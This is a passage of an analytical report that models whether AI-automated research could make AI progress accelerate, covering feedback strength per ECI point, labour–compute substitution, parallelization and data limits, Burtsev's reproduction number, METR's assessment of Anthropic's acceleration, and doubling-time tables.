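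The main difficulty is the number of teams needed, because research output varies a great deal and one ECI point has a small effect. Suppose a typical team's output differs from the average by about 50 percent, and each ECI point adds 5 percent. By the usual statistical standards, the laboratory would need about 400 teams in each group to detect a difference of two ECI points, which no laboratory has. With models eight points apart, about 25 teams in each group would be enough. But the wider gap again gives an average over several models, and some teams would have to work for months with an outdated one. Having each team use both models in turn would reduce the number of teams needed, because the laboratory could compare each team with itself.

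Cheaper measurements could supply some of the missing data. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more accurately than the workers. It also suggests asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then taking AI away from some of them.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, some about the oversight of AI and others about how much of the research it does. These are the most useful for estimating feedback strength:

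| Metric | What it would add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI, and mixed teams on the same research tasks | A direct measure, if repeated with each new model | Participants' skills differ from one trial to the next |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | The growth in algorithmic efficiency that more research effort should produce | It does not separate AI's contribution from people's |
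| Staff surveys by team and type of task | Uplift in different parts of research | People judge their own gains poorly |
| Researchers' working time, from tracking software | The time people save on some tasks and spend on checking AI | Privacy |
| Research compute by use | The share that runs AI workers | Companies need a way to classify compute |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A way to turn shares of compute into shares of spending | It combines experiments with AI workers |

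Chan and colleagues consider the last two relatively straightforward for companies to report. Together they would give S(K), the number missing from the spending route. Companies that do not want to publish them could report them to governments in confidence, to be combined into industry totals.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have reported on their contributors' productivity. OpenAI has also published the speed of its experiments and how often agents succeed or need a person to step in on tasks of different lengths. If it reported those success rates for each new model on the same set of tasks, forecasters could at least see which kinds of research each model can do that the previous one couldn't.

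## Checking what could limit the feedback

An estimate of feedback strength applies to a laboratory with its present mix of people, AI workers and chips. Once AI does most of the research, AI labour could grow a thousandfold while the supply of chips for experiments barely grows. How much the extra labour achieves depends on whether it can replace scarce inputs such as chips.

### Labour and compute

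Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of labour rises by one percent relative to compute, a firm uses σ percent more compute per unit of labour. Values above 1 indicate substitutes and values below 1 complements. A standard formula for research effort is

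R = (w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experimental compute, L is cognitive labour from people and AI together, and w is the weight of compute. Suppose E and L both start at 1 and the weights are equal. At a σ of 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten times the labour gives

R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

Even infinite labour would only remove the second term, so R can never exceed 2. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L, so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the effort, and effort has no upper limit.

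| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | Just under 2 | 2 |

A larger weight on compute lowers the ceiling. With a weight of 0.7, roughly the share of spending that goes to experiments at Z.ai and MiniMax, a σ of 0.5 gives a ceiling of only 1.4.

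Feedback weakens well before effort reaches the ceiling. In the bottom row, one percent more labour raises effort by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.09 percent once labour has grown tenfold. Compute's share of the laboratory's research spending would also rise from 50 to 91 percent, if the price of each input reflects what a little more of it would add. At a σ of 1, that share would stay at 50 percent.

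### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether software progress could explode on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the answer depends on whether λ exceeds β in the Jones equation. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this requirement implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

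To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over those years, and they measured how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second calculation counts near-frontier experiments instead of compute, because larger models may need larger experiments to improve them. They divided research compute by the compute of frontier training runs to get this count. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

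The same spending history can support the view that compute substitutes for research labour or the view that the two are complements. Suppose the price of compute halves, frontier training runs become four times as large, pay stays the same, and companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Compute's share of spending rose as its price fell, as one would expect if it substitutes for labour. But a near-frontier experiment now costs twice as much, so the share spent on experiments rose as they became more expensive, as one would expect if experiments and labour are complements.

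Whitfill and Wu do not know which estimate is right, and they have doubts about the data for both. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

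The gap between the two estimates remained with 2024 left out or with only DeepMind's data. Another way of pricing compute lowered the first estimate to 0.89, which is technically on the side of complements. With equal weights, however, the ceiling would be around 300 times the original effort, so compute would be a much looser limit than in the second calculation.

### Doing more with the same chips

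Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute limits AI research less than estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) from other industries suggest. Those estimates, including one of 0.7 for American manufacturing, imply that unlimited labour could speed up software progress by a maximum factor of between 2 and 100. The note considers a maximum below 10 implausible and puts σ for AI research most likely between 0.83 and 1.

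The figures from other industries typically cover only twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Firms also find better uses for a plentiful input over time, and fast AI workers might reorganise research within weeks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency also lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips.

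One objection is that only near-frontier experiments count, and better algorithms do not increase their number. Forethought replies that algorithms have kept improving even though the world's capacity for such experiments has been shrinking for a decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the chip stock 3.3-fold, the number of near-frontier experiments the chips can support falls by 27 percent a year. The continued improvement is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, since the number of researchers was rising quickly in the same years and may have made up for the loss.

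The note also claims that the difference between 0.83 and 1 matters little until AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. By the formula above, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies effort by 10 at 0.83 and by 32 at 1, which is already a threefold difference. The author estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

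Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even a σ of 1 carries a penalty. If compute has a weight of two thirds, doubling labour alone brings a third as many doublings of efficiency as doubling both inputs. They therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. The loop strength used here already includes this penalty. Feedback strength depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers, so dividing r by three as well would count the penalty twice.

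Ho and Whitfill think better evidence has to come from experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the algorithms. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though a test at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run.

Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well as compute, using AI agents instead of people to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have to be very precise, because with equal weights, doubling labour multiplies effort by 1.46 if σ is 2, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.33 if it is 0.5. A tenfold increase in labour would separate the three cases clearly, and AI agents are the only researchers a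 laboratory could multiply by ten for a few weeks.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers and chips a laboratory has. Suppose an improvement takes 12 experiments, each lasting a week and depending on the result of the one before. More chips would let the laboratory pursue other ideas at the same time, but this improvement would still take 12 weeks. Chips that ran twice as fast would cut that to six weeks.

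The Jones equation doesn't limit how much progress can be sped up by adding researchers. A λ below 1 allows for duplicated effort, but every doubling of effort still multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could deliver any improvement in five minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes a ceiling. Effective effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls these tools "parallelization technology" and gives the example of software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project.

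Suppose the available effort grows tenfold a year, while the amount that the tools can absorb starts higher but only doubles.

| Year | Effort available | Effort the tools can absorb | Effort that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

Effective effort grows tenfold in the first year, fourfold in the second and twofold in the third. The first year's results would not show the ceiling. Later, spending on AI workers would rise much faster than algorithmic efficiency, agents would increasingly repeat each other's work, and the laboratory would have reason to spend more on faster chips and coordination software.

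This changes what we can infer from past growth. In the usual model, if efficiency has grown faster than research effort, automating research leads to an explosion. Trammell accepts that conclusion only if the tools improve at least as fast as effort grows. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. If efficiency has grown more slowly than effort, his model, like the usual one, gives no explosion on fixed inputs. He thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, so past growth provides little evidence about the ceiling itself.

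AI workers may be far easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. Copies of one model also share blind spots. In Interconnects, Lambert likewise expects extra agents to add little because similar models keep coming up with similar solutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a more gradual limit, because a growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide up, making each further researcher harder to use.

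Hardly anyone has studied how high the ceiling is. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work. Fixing the period helps to separate crowding from ideas running out. METR found that agents gained little from larger budgets, but that result does not separate the two.

### Help with only part of the problem

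AI may improve some algorithms much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where building a model takes two processes, both necessary, whose compute costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose AI improves only the second process, and both start at 1.

| A2 | Overall efficiency A | Gain since the start | Rise in A when A2 rises by 1% |
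|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | None | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.3-fold | 0.33% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.6-fold | 0.20% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.9-fold | 0.06% |

A can never exceed 1, twice its starting value, however good the second process becomes. The right-hand column is one factor in this loop's strength, so a loop strong enough to accelerate in the top row may be too weak to do so in the second. The limit on A depends heavily on the starting cost shares. If the process that AI improves accounts for 90 percent of the cost at the start, overall efficiency can rise tenfold before it stalls.

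An outside observer would see a burst of progress followed by a stall. Inside the laboratory, the neglected process's share of compute would grow from 50 percent in the top row to 94 percent in the bottom row. The stall would end if a later model could help with that process too.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test. If laboratories reported which kinds of algorithm AI was improving, forecasters could judge how long a burst of progress might last.

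### Improvements that need larger training runs

Some algorithms help only at a scale that a laboratory may not be able to afford. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested brought a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for what they could not test still gave a total of less than 100-fold.

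Comparing model designs at different sizes revealed most of the missing progress. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trends to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which is far less than the largest runs used, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes that help more at larger scale, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

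The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, whose models had at most 29 million parameters, and the total is sensitive to small errors in the fitted trends. The study also leaves out reasoning models and other advances since 2023, which may scale differently.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case of such a bias, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, the elasticity of capability to A drops from 1 to zero, which reduces the strength of the feedback loop to zero.

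During this stall, extra training compute would be unusually valuable, because a larger run could exploit algorithms that the laboratory already had. If T was 100 and A had reached 400, doubling T would quadruple capability from 10,000 to 40,000. The laboratory would therefore have reason to shift its spending towards training compute. Until it got more chips, the laboratory would look from outside as if it had run out of ideas.

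Scale may also limit how much compute researchers can save by running smaller experiments. A method that mainly helps large training runs may look unremarkable in a small one, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. But academic laboratories already look for methods that suit small budgets, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to do the same.

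Scale-dependent progress also makes the growth of A hard to interpret. In one of their examples, a series of ever larger models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but keeps a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who uses the 63 percent rate could therefore expect gains that today's laboratories, which already use Transformers, will not get.

### Data and human judgement

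Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress may come from better data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of it does. A laboratory may be able to benefit only once from filtering out poor training text. However, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. AI can also help to filter data, write new problems and build the environments in which models practise. If data became scarce, laboratories would spend a rising share of their budgets on buying or producing it.

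The argument that human judgement could limit the feedback rests largely on researchers' experience. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the final constraints will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. He also expects people to keep deciding how to use billions of dollars' worth of compute. The experimental evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and another in which AI was weak at both choosing and carrying out research.

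*TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. It estimates that taste now doubles with every 4.6 ECI points. Better taste gets more progress out of each unit of experimental compute, so it would ease shortages of both compute and human judgement.

If each doubling of taste doubles the value of an experiment, each ECI point raises that value by about 15 percent, but only for experiments that AI directs. In a laboratory that spends 70 percent of its research budget on experiments, research effort would rise by about 10 percent per point if AI directed all of them, and by 1 percent if AI directed a tenth. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of takeoff, had used a figure of about 8 ECI points per doubling. With 4.6 instead, better taste alone made progress ever faster in 88 percent of simulations, up from 51 percent.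 *TasteVal* calls these results naive extrapolations, since they rest on the assumption that the recent rate of improvement will continue.

The limit that human judgement places on progress also depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks that only people can do now. If people must still do a tenth of the work, a laboratory can get at most ten times as much done, however fast its AI becomes. If the next model reduces that share to a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI both does its own tasks more cheaply and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. If the first effect outpaced the second, human work would take up a growing share of research costs, even as AI did more of the research.

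## Combining the estimates to test for acceleration

Multiplying the estimates of the returns to research, the feedback strength and the elasticity of capability shows whether AI progress would speed up in a laboratory that stopped hiring people and buying chips.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as diagrams, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it affects and an elasticity on each arrow. The strength of a path is the product of its elasticities, and the total effect is the sum of the path strengths.

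Whether growth accelerates depends on how algorithmic efficiency (A) affects its own yearly improvement, the amount added to A in a year. If A is 100 and the yearly improvement is 20, A is growing by 20 percent a year. When A reaches 101, the improvement must be 20.2 to keep growth at 20 percent. So growth accelerates only if a one percent rise in A raises the yearly improvement by more than one percent.

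A affects its own improvement through two paths. In the first, one percent more A raises capability by c percent, and one percent more capability raises research effort by f percent, where f is the feedback strength. One percent more effort raises the improvement by λ percent in the Jones equation, so the strength of this path is λ × f × c.

The second path is the direct effect of A. For a given research effort, one percent more A lowers the growth rate by β percent because ideas get harder to find. But the same growth rate now applies to an A that is one percent larger, so the improvement changes by 1 − β percent. Adding the two paths gives the condition

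(1 − β) + λ × f × c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ × f × c > β, and dividing by β gives

(λ / β) × f × c > 1

Since λ / β is the returns to research (r), the left side is the loop strength. Dividing by β is valid only if β is positive. If β were zero, ideas would not get harder to find, and any feedback would make growth accelerate.

The table shows the three possible outcomes when staff and chips stay fixed, λ and β are both 0.5, and c is 6.5.

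| Feedback strength | Loop strength | Growth rate each time A doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Falls by 11% | Progress slows |
| 0.154 | 1 | Stays the same | Exponential growth |
| 0.20 | 1.3 | Rises by 11% | Self-sustaining acceleration |

The loop strength determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. If λ and β were both 0.1, r would still be 1 and the loop strength in the bottom row would still be 1.3, but the growth rate would rise by only 2 percent each time A doubled.

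### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1 and a c of 6.5. The feedback strength then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point must add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if it got 15 percent more research done by switching to the newer model.

They compare this threshold with the 9 percent per point implied by the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff survey. On a log scale, the feedback strength is ln 4 / 16, or 0.087, and the loop strength is

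1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

The loop is therefore a little over half as strong as it would need to be to produce acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and say they have almost no evidence for the feedback strength. Their estimate of r also assumes steady growth, which strong feedback would disrupt. In their note for METR, two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

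Their conclusion also covers only the recent past. They think the feedback is getting stronger, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If the loop strength did rise above one, it might not stay there, because any of the elasticities could fall again.

### Changing the inputs

The next table, which is not from their paper, gives the loop strength for other values of uplift, algorithmic progress and the growth of research effort.

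| Uplift after 16 ECI points | Yearly growth of A | Yearly growth of effort | r | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.7 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 0.59 |

The result reverses in the third row only because that row uses a different published estimate of algorithmic progress. If research effort grows more than about 3.7-fold a year, the loop strength falls below 1 again, and effort may well be growing that fast now that laboratories are adding so many AI workers. Ho and Whitfill note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so the uncertainty about r is enough to change the answer.

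However, every row counts a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in research effort, even though research effort also includes experiments. Weighting people's productivity by staff's share of spending, about 30 percent, lowers the loop strength from 0.56 to 0.17 in the first row and from 1.18 to 0.35 in the third. With Redwood Research's weight of 55 percent, it falls to 0.31 and 0.65 respectively. These corrections make a loop strength below one more likely than it appears from the table, unless AI also makes experiments much more productive.

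In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam also puts the loop strength well below one. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

The main reason to expect a higher figure is that the 9 percent is an average, and the newest models may add more per point. If uplift doubled over the last four points, the loop strength over those points would be 1.13 without the correction for experiments and 0.34 with it, using a staff weight of 30 percent.

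Newer survey figures also suggest a steep recent rise in uplift. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 put their uplift at around 12, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, the doubling would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the internal model were less than 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. With a staff weight of 30 percent, the gap would have to be less than 1.4 points.

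These figures come from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers them very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Two loops outside the calculation

The calibration covers only one loop, in which better training algorithms lead to better AI, which improves the algorithms. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop for algorithms that reduce the computing power needed to run AI. These let a laboratory run more AI workers on the same chips, and the extra workers can improve both kinds of algorithm.

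If r is 1 for both kinds, and one percent more AI workers raises research effort by s percent, then by their formula the combined strength is the original loop strength divided by 1 − s. An s of 0.1 would raise the strength from 0.56 to 0.63, and an s of 0.44 would raise it to 1. But in METR's NanoGPT study, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the second loop is currently weak.

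In another loop, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which allow larger training runs and better AI, even if the algorithms never change. If chip prices stayed constant, this loop would accelerate on its own once each ECI point raised the laboratory's budget by more than about 15 percent. The threshold is the same as for research because the elasticity of capability to training compute is also 6.5.

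AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. If a year brings 10 to 15 ECI points and better AI causes all of that growth, each point adds 8 to 12 percent to revenue. That gives the money loop a strength of 0.5 to 0.7. The strengths of the money and research loops add up, so if the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the total would exceed one.

This estimate is generous, since revenue also grows for other reasons, and investors supply most of what laboratories spend. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect these loops to be slower. Such acceleration would also need more and more chips, so it would not count as self-sustaining.

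### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides direct evidence of acceleration. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of ECI. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

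Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even a real doubling of the pace would not show that the loop strength is above one. Suppose growth in staff and chips raises capability at a steady rate, and the loop strength is 0.5. Each extra percent of growth then leads to another 0.5 percent, which leads to another 0.25 percent, and so on. The total is

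1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

Feedback of this strength eventually doubles the pace of progress, but progress would still slow down if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing. The same formula gives a multiplier of 1.4 for a loop strength of 0.28, 2.3 for 0.56, and 10 for 0.9.

If AI accounts for 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, a loop strength of about 0.4 could explain it. This estimate assumes that progress has already fully adjusted to the feedback and that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If either assumption is wrong, the loop strength is higher. The measured acceleration is therefore compatible with loop strengths both below and above one.

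The public dispute over METR's result is also partly about whether the acceleration comes from feedback or outside inputs. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports an objection that spending on compute seems to drive Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than capability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Faster growth in chips for experiments would also count as an outside input, but METR tentatively estimates that all causes other than AI account for only about 20 percent of the acceleration.

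### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at the same threshold by a different route. He asks whether a small extra gain in capability grows or fades as it passes from one AI system to the next. The answer depends on a reproduction number,

R = χ × a / σ

where R no longer stands for research effort. The gain, a, is how much one more unit of capability could raise the productivity of later research. The Greek letter χ (chi) is the share of this gain that reaches the successor, and σ here is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. If R is above one, extra gains grow from round to round.

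The share χ can be low even in a highly automated laboratory. If AI agents propose 100 useful changes but the laboratory has time to test and adopt only 50, the other 50 contribute nothing to the next system. A laboratory with many human researchers can have a higher χ if it evaluates and adopts the AI's work efficiently.

Burtsev measures capability on a log scale, based on how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. If his measure of capability is set equal to log A, his condition is the same as the one above. One percent more A lowers the growth rate by β percent through rising difficulty, so σ is β. It also raises the growth rate by λ × f × c percent through extra research, so χ × a is λ × f × c. R is then

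λ × f × c / β

which is the loop strength. With λ and β both at 0.5, the calibration gives 0.28 / 0.5, or 0.56 again. A feedback strength measured from completed research already allows for gains that never reach the successor, so multiplying it by χ would count those losses twice.

Burtsev's model also allows progress to be very fast without amplification. If a laboratory becomes twice as productive for reasons unrelated to AI, it advances twice as fast, but R stays the same because the laboratory also reaches the harder problems sooner.

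Amplification can also begin unnoticed. The table uses Burtsev's equation to show how fast a small lead in log A would grow if R were 1.2, σ were 0.5 and a gain took half a year to lead to better research.

| Growth rate of A | Growth rate of the lead, per year | Time for the lead to double |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to tripling every year | 0.08 | 8.3 years |
| 10 times that rate | 0.27 | 2.6 years |
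| 100 times that rate | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| No limit | 0.36 | 1.9 years |

In the top row, R is already clearly above one, but an extra gain takes more than eight years to double. Growth that slow would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in benchmark scores. Burtsev concludes that forecasters need to measure the feedback and the rising difficulty directly, because they cannot tell from the slope of a capability trend whether R has passed one.

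The bottom row shows the limit set by the delay, written τ (tau). However fast research becomes, the growth rate of the lead cannot exceed

ln(R) / τ

because each trip around the loop multiplies the lead by at most R. With two trips a year and an R of 1.2, the lead grows at most 1.44-fold a year, a growth rate of 0.36. Halving the delay would double this maximum. A fixed delay also rules out singular growth, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows, since only a finite number of rounds fit into any period.

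### From 72 years to less than half a year

To illustrate the model, Burtsev simulates progress towards two capability thresholds, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). On his scale, today's systems are at 0, AGI at 0.5, ASI at 0.8, and the limit of the current research approach at 1. Research gets harder as capability nears the limit. The share of gains that reaches the successor starts at one half and rises towards one, and the delay is always half a year.

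His four scenarios differ only in the size of the gain, a. The table also includes his baseline without feedback. The peak values of R follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Gain, a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
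| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the smooth scaling scenario, R never comes close to one, but feedback still shortens the gap by 19 years. In the weak scenario, R barely exceeds one and falls back below it well before AGI, yet the gap shrinks from 72 years to about 12. Capability gained during a brief period of amplification remains after it ends. In the rapid scenario, R stays above one until after the system reaches ASI.

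Burtsev chose the 24 years to AGI to match expert surveys, and the 72-year gap follows from his assumption about how quickly research gets harder, so these dates are not forecasts. Without feedback, progress at the ASI threshold is 4 percent as fast as at the start. He says there is not yet direct evidence to determine the gain, the rising difficulty or the share that reaches the successor, and that he picked values to show different kinds of behaviour. A research breakthrough could also move the limit and start another period of amplification.

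Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two identical laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own, and each gains 0.5 from the other's progress. The R of the pair is 1.1, so gains grow across the two laboratories although neither could sustain them alone. In his simulations, three laboratories that share their advances widely go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three more secretive ones, even though the open group puts in 20 percent less research effort. These values are illustrative too, but the extension reveals a weakness in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which combines growth rates for the whole industry with the uplift reported at one company. The resulting 0.56 therefore measures neither Anthropic's own loop nor the industry's.

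## Running the loop forward in time

How many months a given gain in capability takes depends on the starting pace of progress as well as on the loop strength.

The simplest case is a laboratory where AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A). The loop strength then equals the returns to research (r), and the Jones equation becomes

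g(A) = θ × A^k, with k = λ − β = β(r − 1)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^k, so the next doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long. If β is 0.5 and r is 1.2, k is 0.1 and each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last. If r is 0.8 instead, k is −0.1 and each doubling takes 7 percent longer.

### Ten doublings

Suppose A was tripling every year before automation, or doubling every 7.6 months, and automation immediately makes progress five times as fast. The first doubling then takes 1.5 months. The table shows how long the laboratory needs for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain. At about 4.5 ECI points per doubling, that gain would add about 45 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

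| r, with β at 0.5 | k | Months with a fivefold speed-up | Months with no speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 15.1 | 75.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 21.1 | 105.5 |

Over this range, the initial speed-up matters more than whether r is above or below 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 turns slowing progress into self-sustaining acceleration, but only cuts the time from 21.1 months to 11.3. The speed-up cuts the time by a factor of five in every row. A laboratory with the speed-up and an r of 0.8 finishes before one with an r of 2 and no speed-up.

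For much larger gains, r matters more. The ratio of the time taken at an r of 0.8 to the time taken at 1.2 grows with every doubling and passes five after about 24 doublings. Forty doublings would take 21 months at an r of 1.2 and 26 years at 0.8.

The speed-up is hard to estimate. If λ is 0.5, a fivefold speed-up takes 25 times the research effort. In their simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They calculate that having more systems would speed up software progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold together. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario expected overall AI progress to speed up between 2-fold and 20-fold. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2-fold to 32-fold for software, with a median of 8-fold.

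In the simulation, doubling this number makes everything happen twice as fast. The later acceleration is much weaker. With the central values, the pace never rises more than about a third above its level just after automation, because r soon falls below 1 as software nears its limits.

The results also depend on how the starting doubling time is defined. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, distinguish the time the next doubling will actually take from the time it would take if growth stayed at its present rate. The first is shorter when growth is accelerating. With a k of 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, their continuous equation reaches infinity after 19.0 months under the first definition and 16.7 under the second. The table above uses the first definition, and under the second the 5.0 months in its top row would become 4.2.

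### Floors on doubling time and generation time

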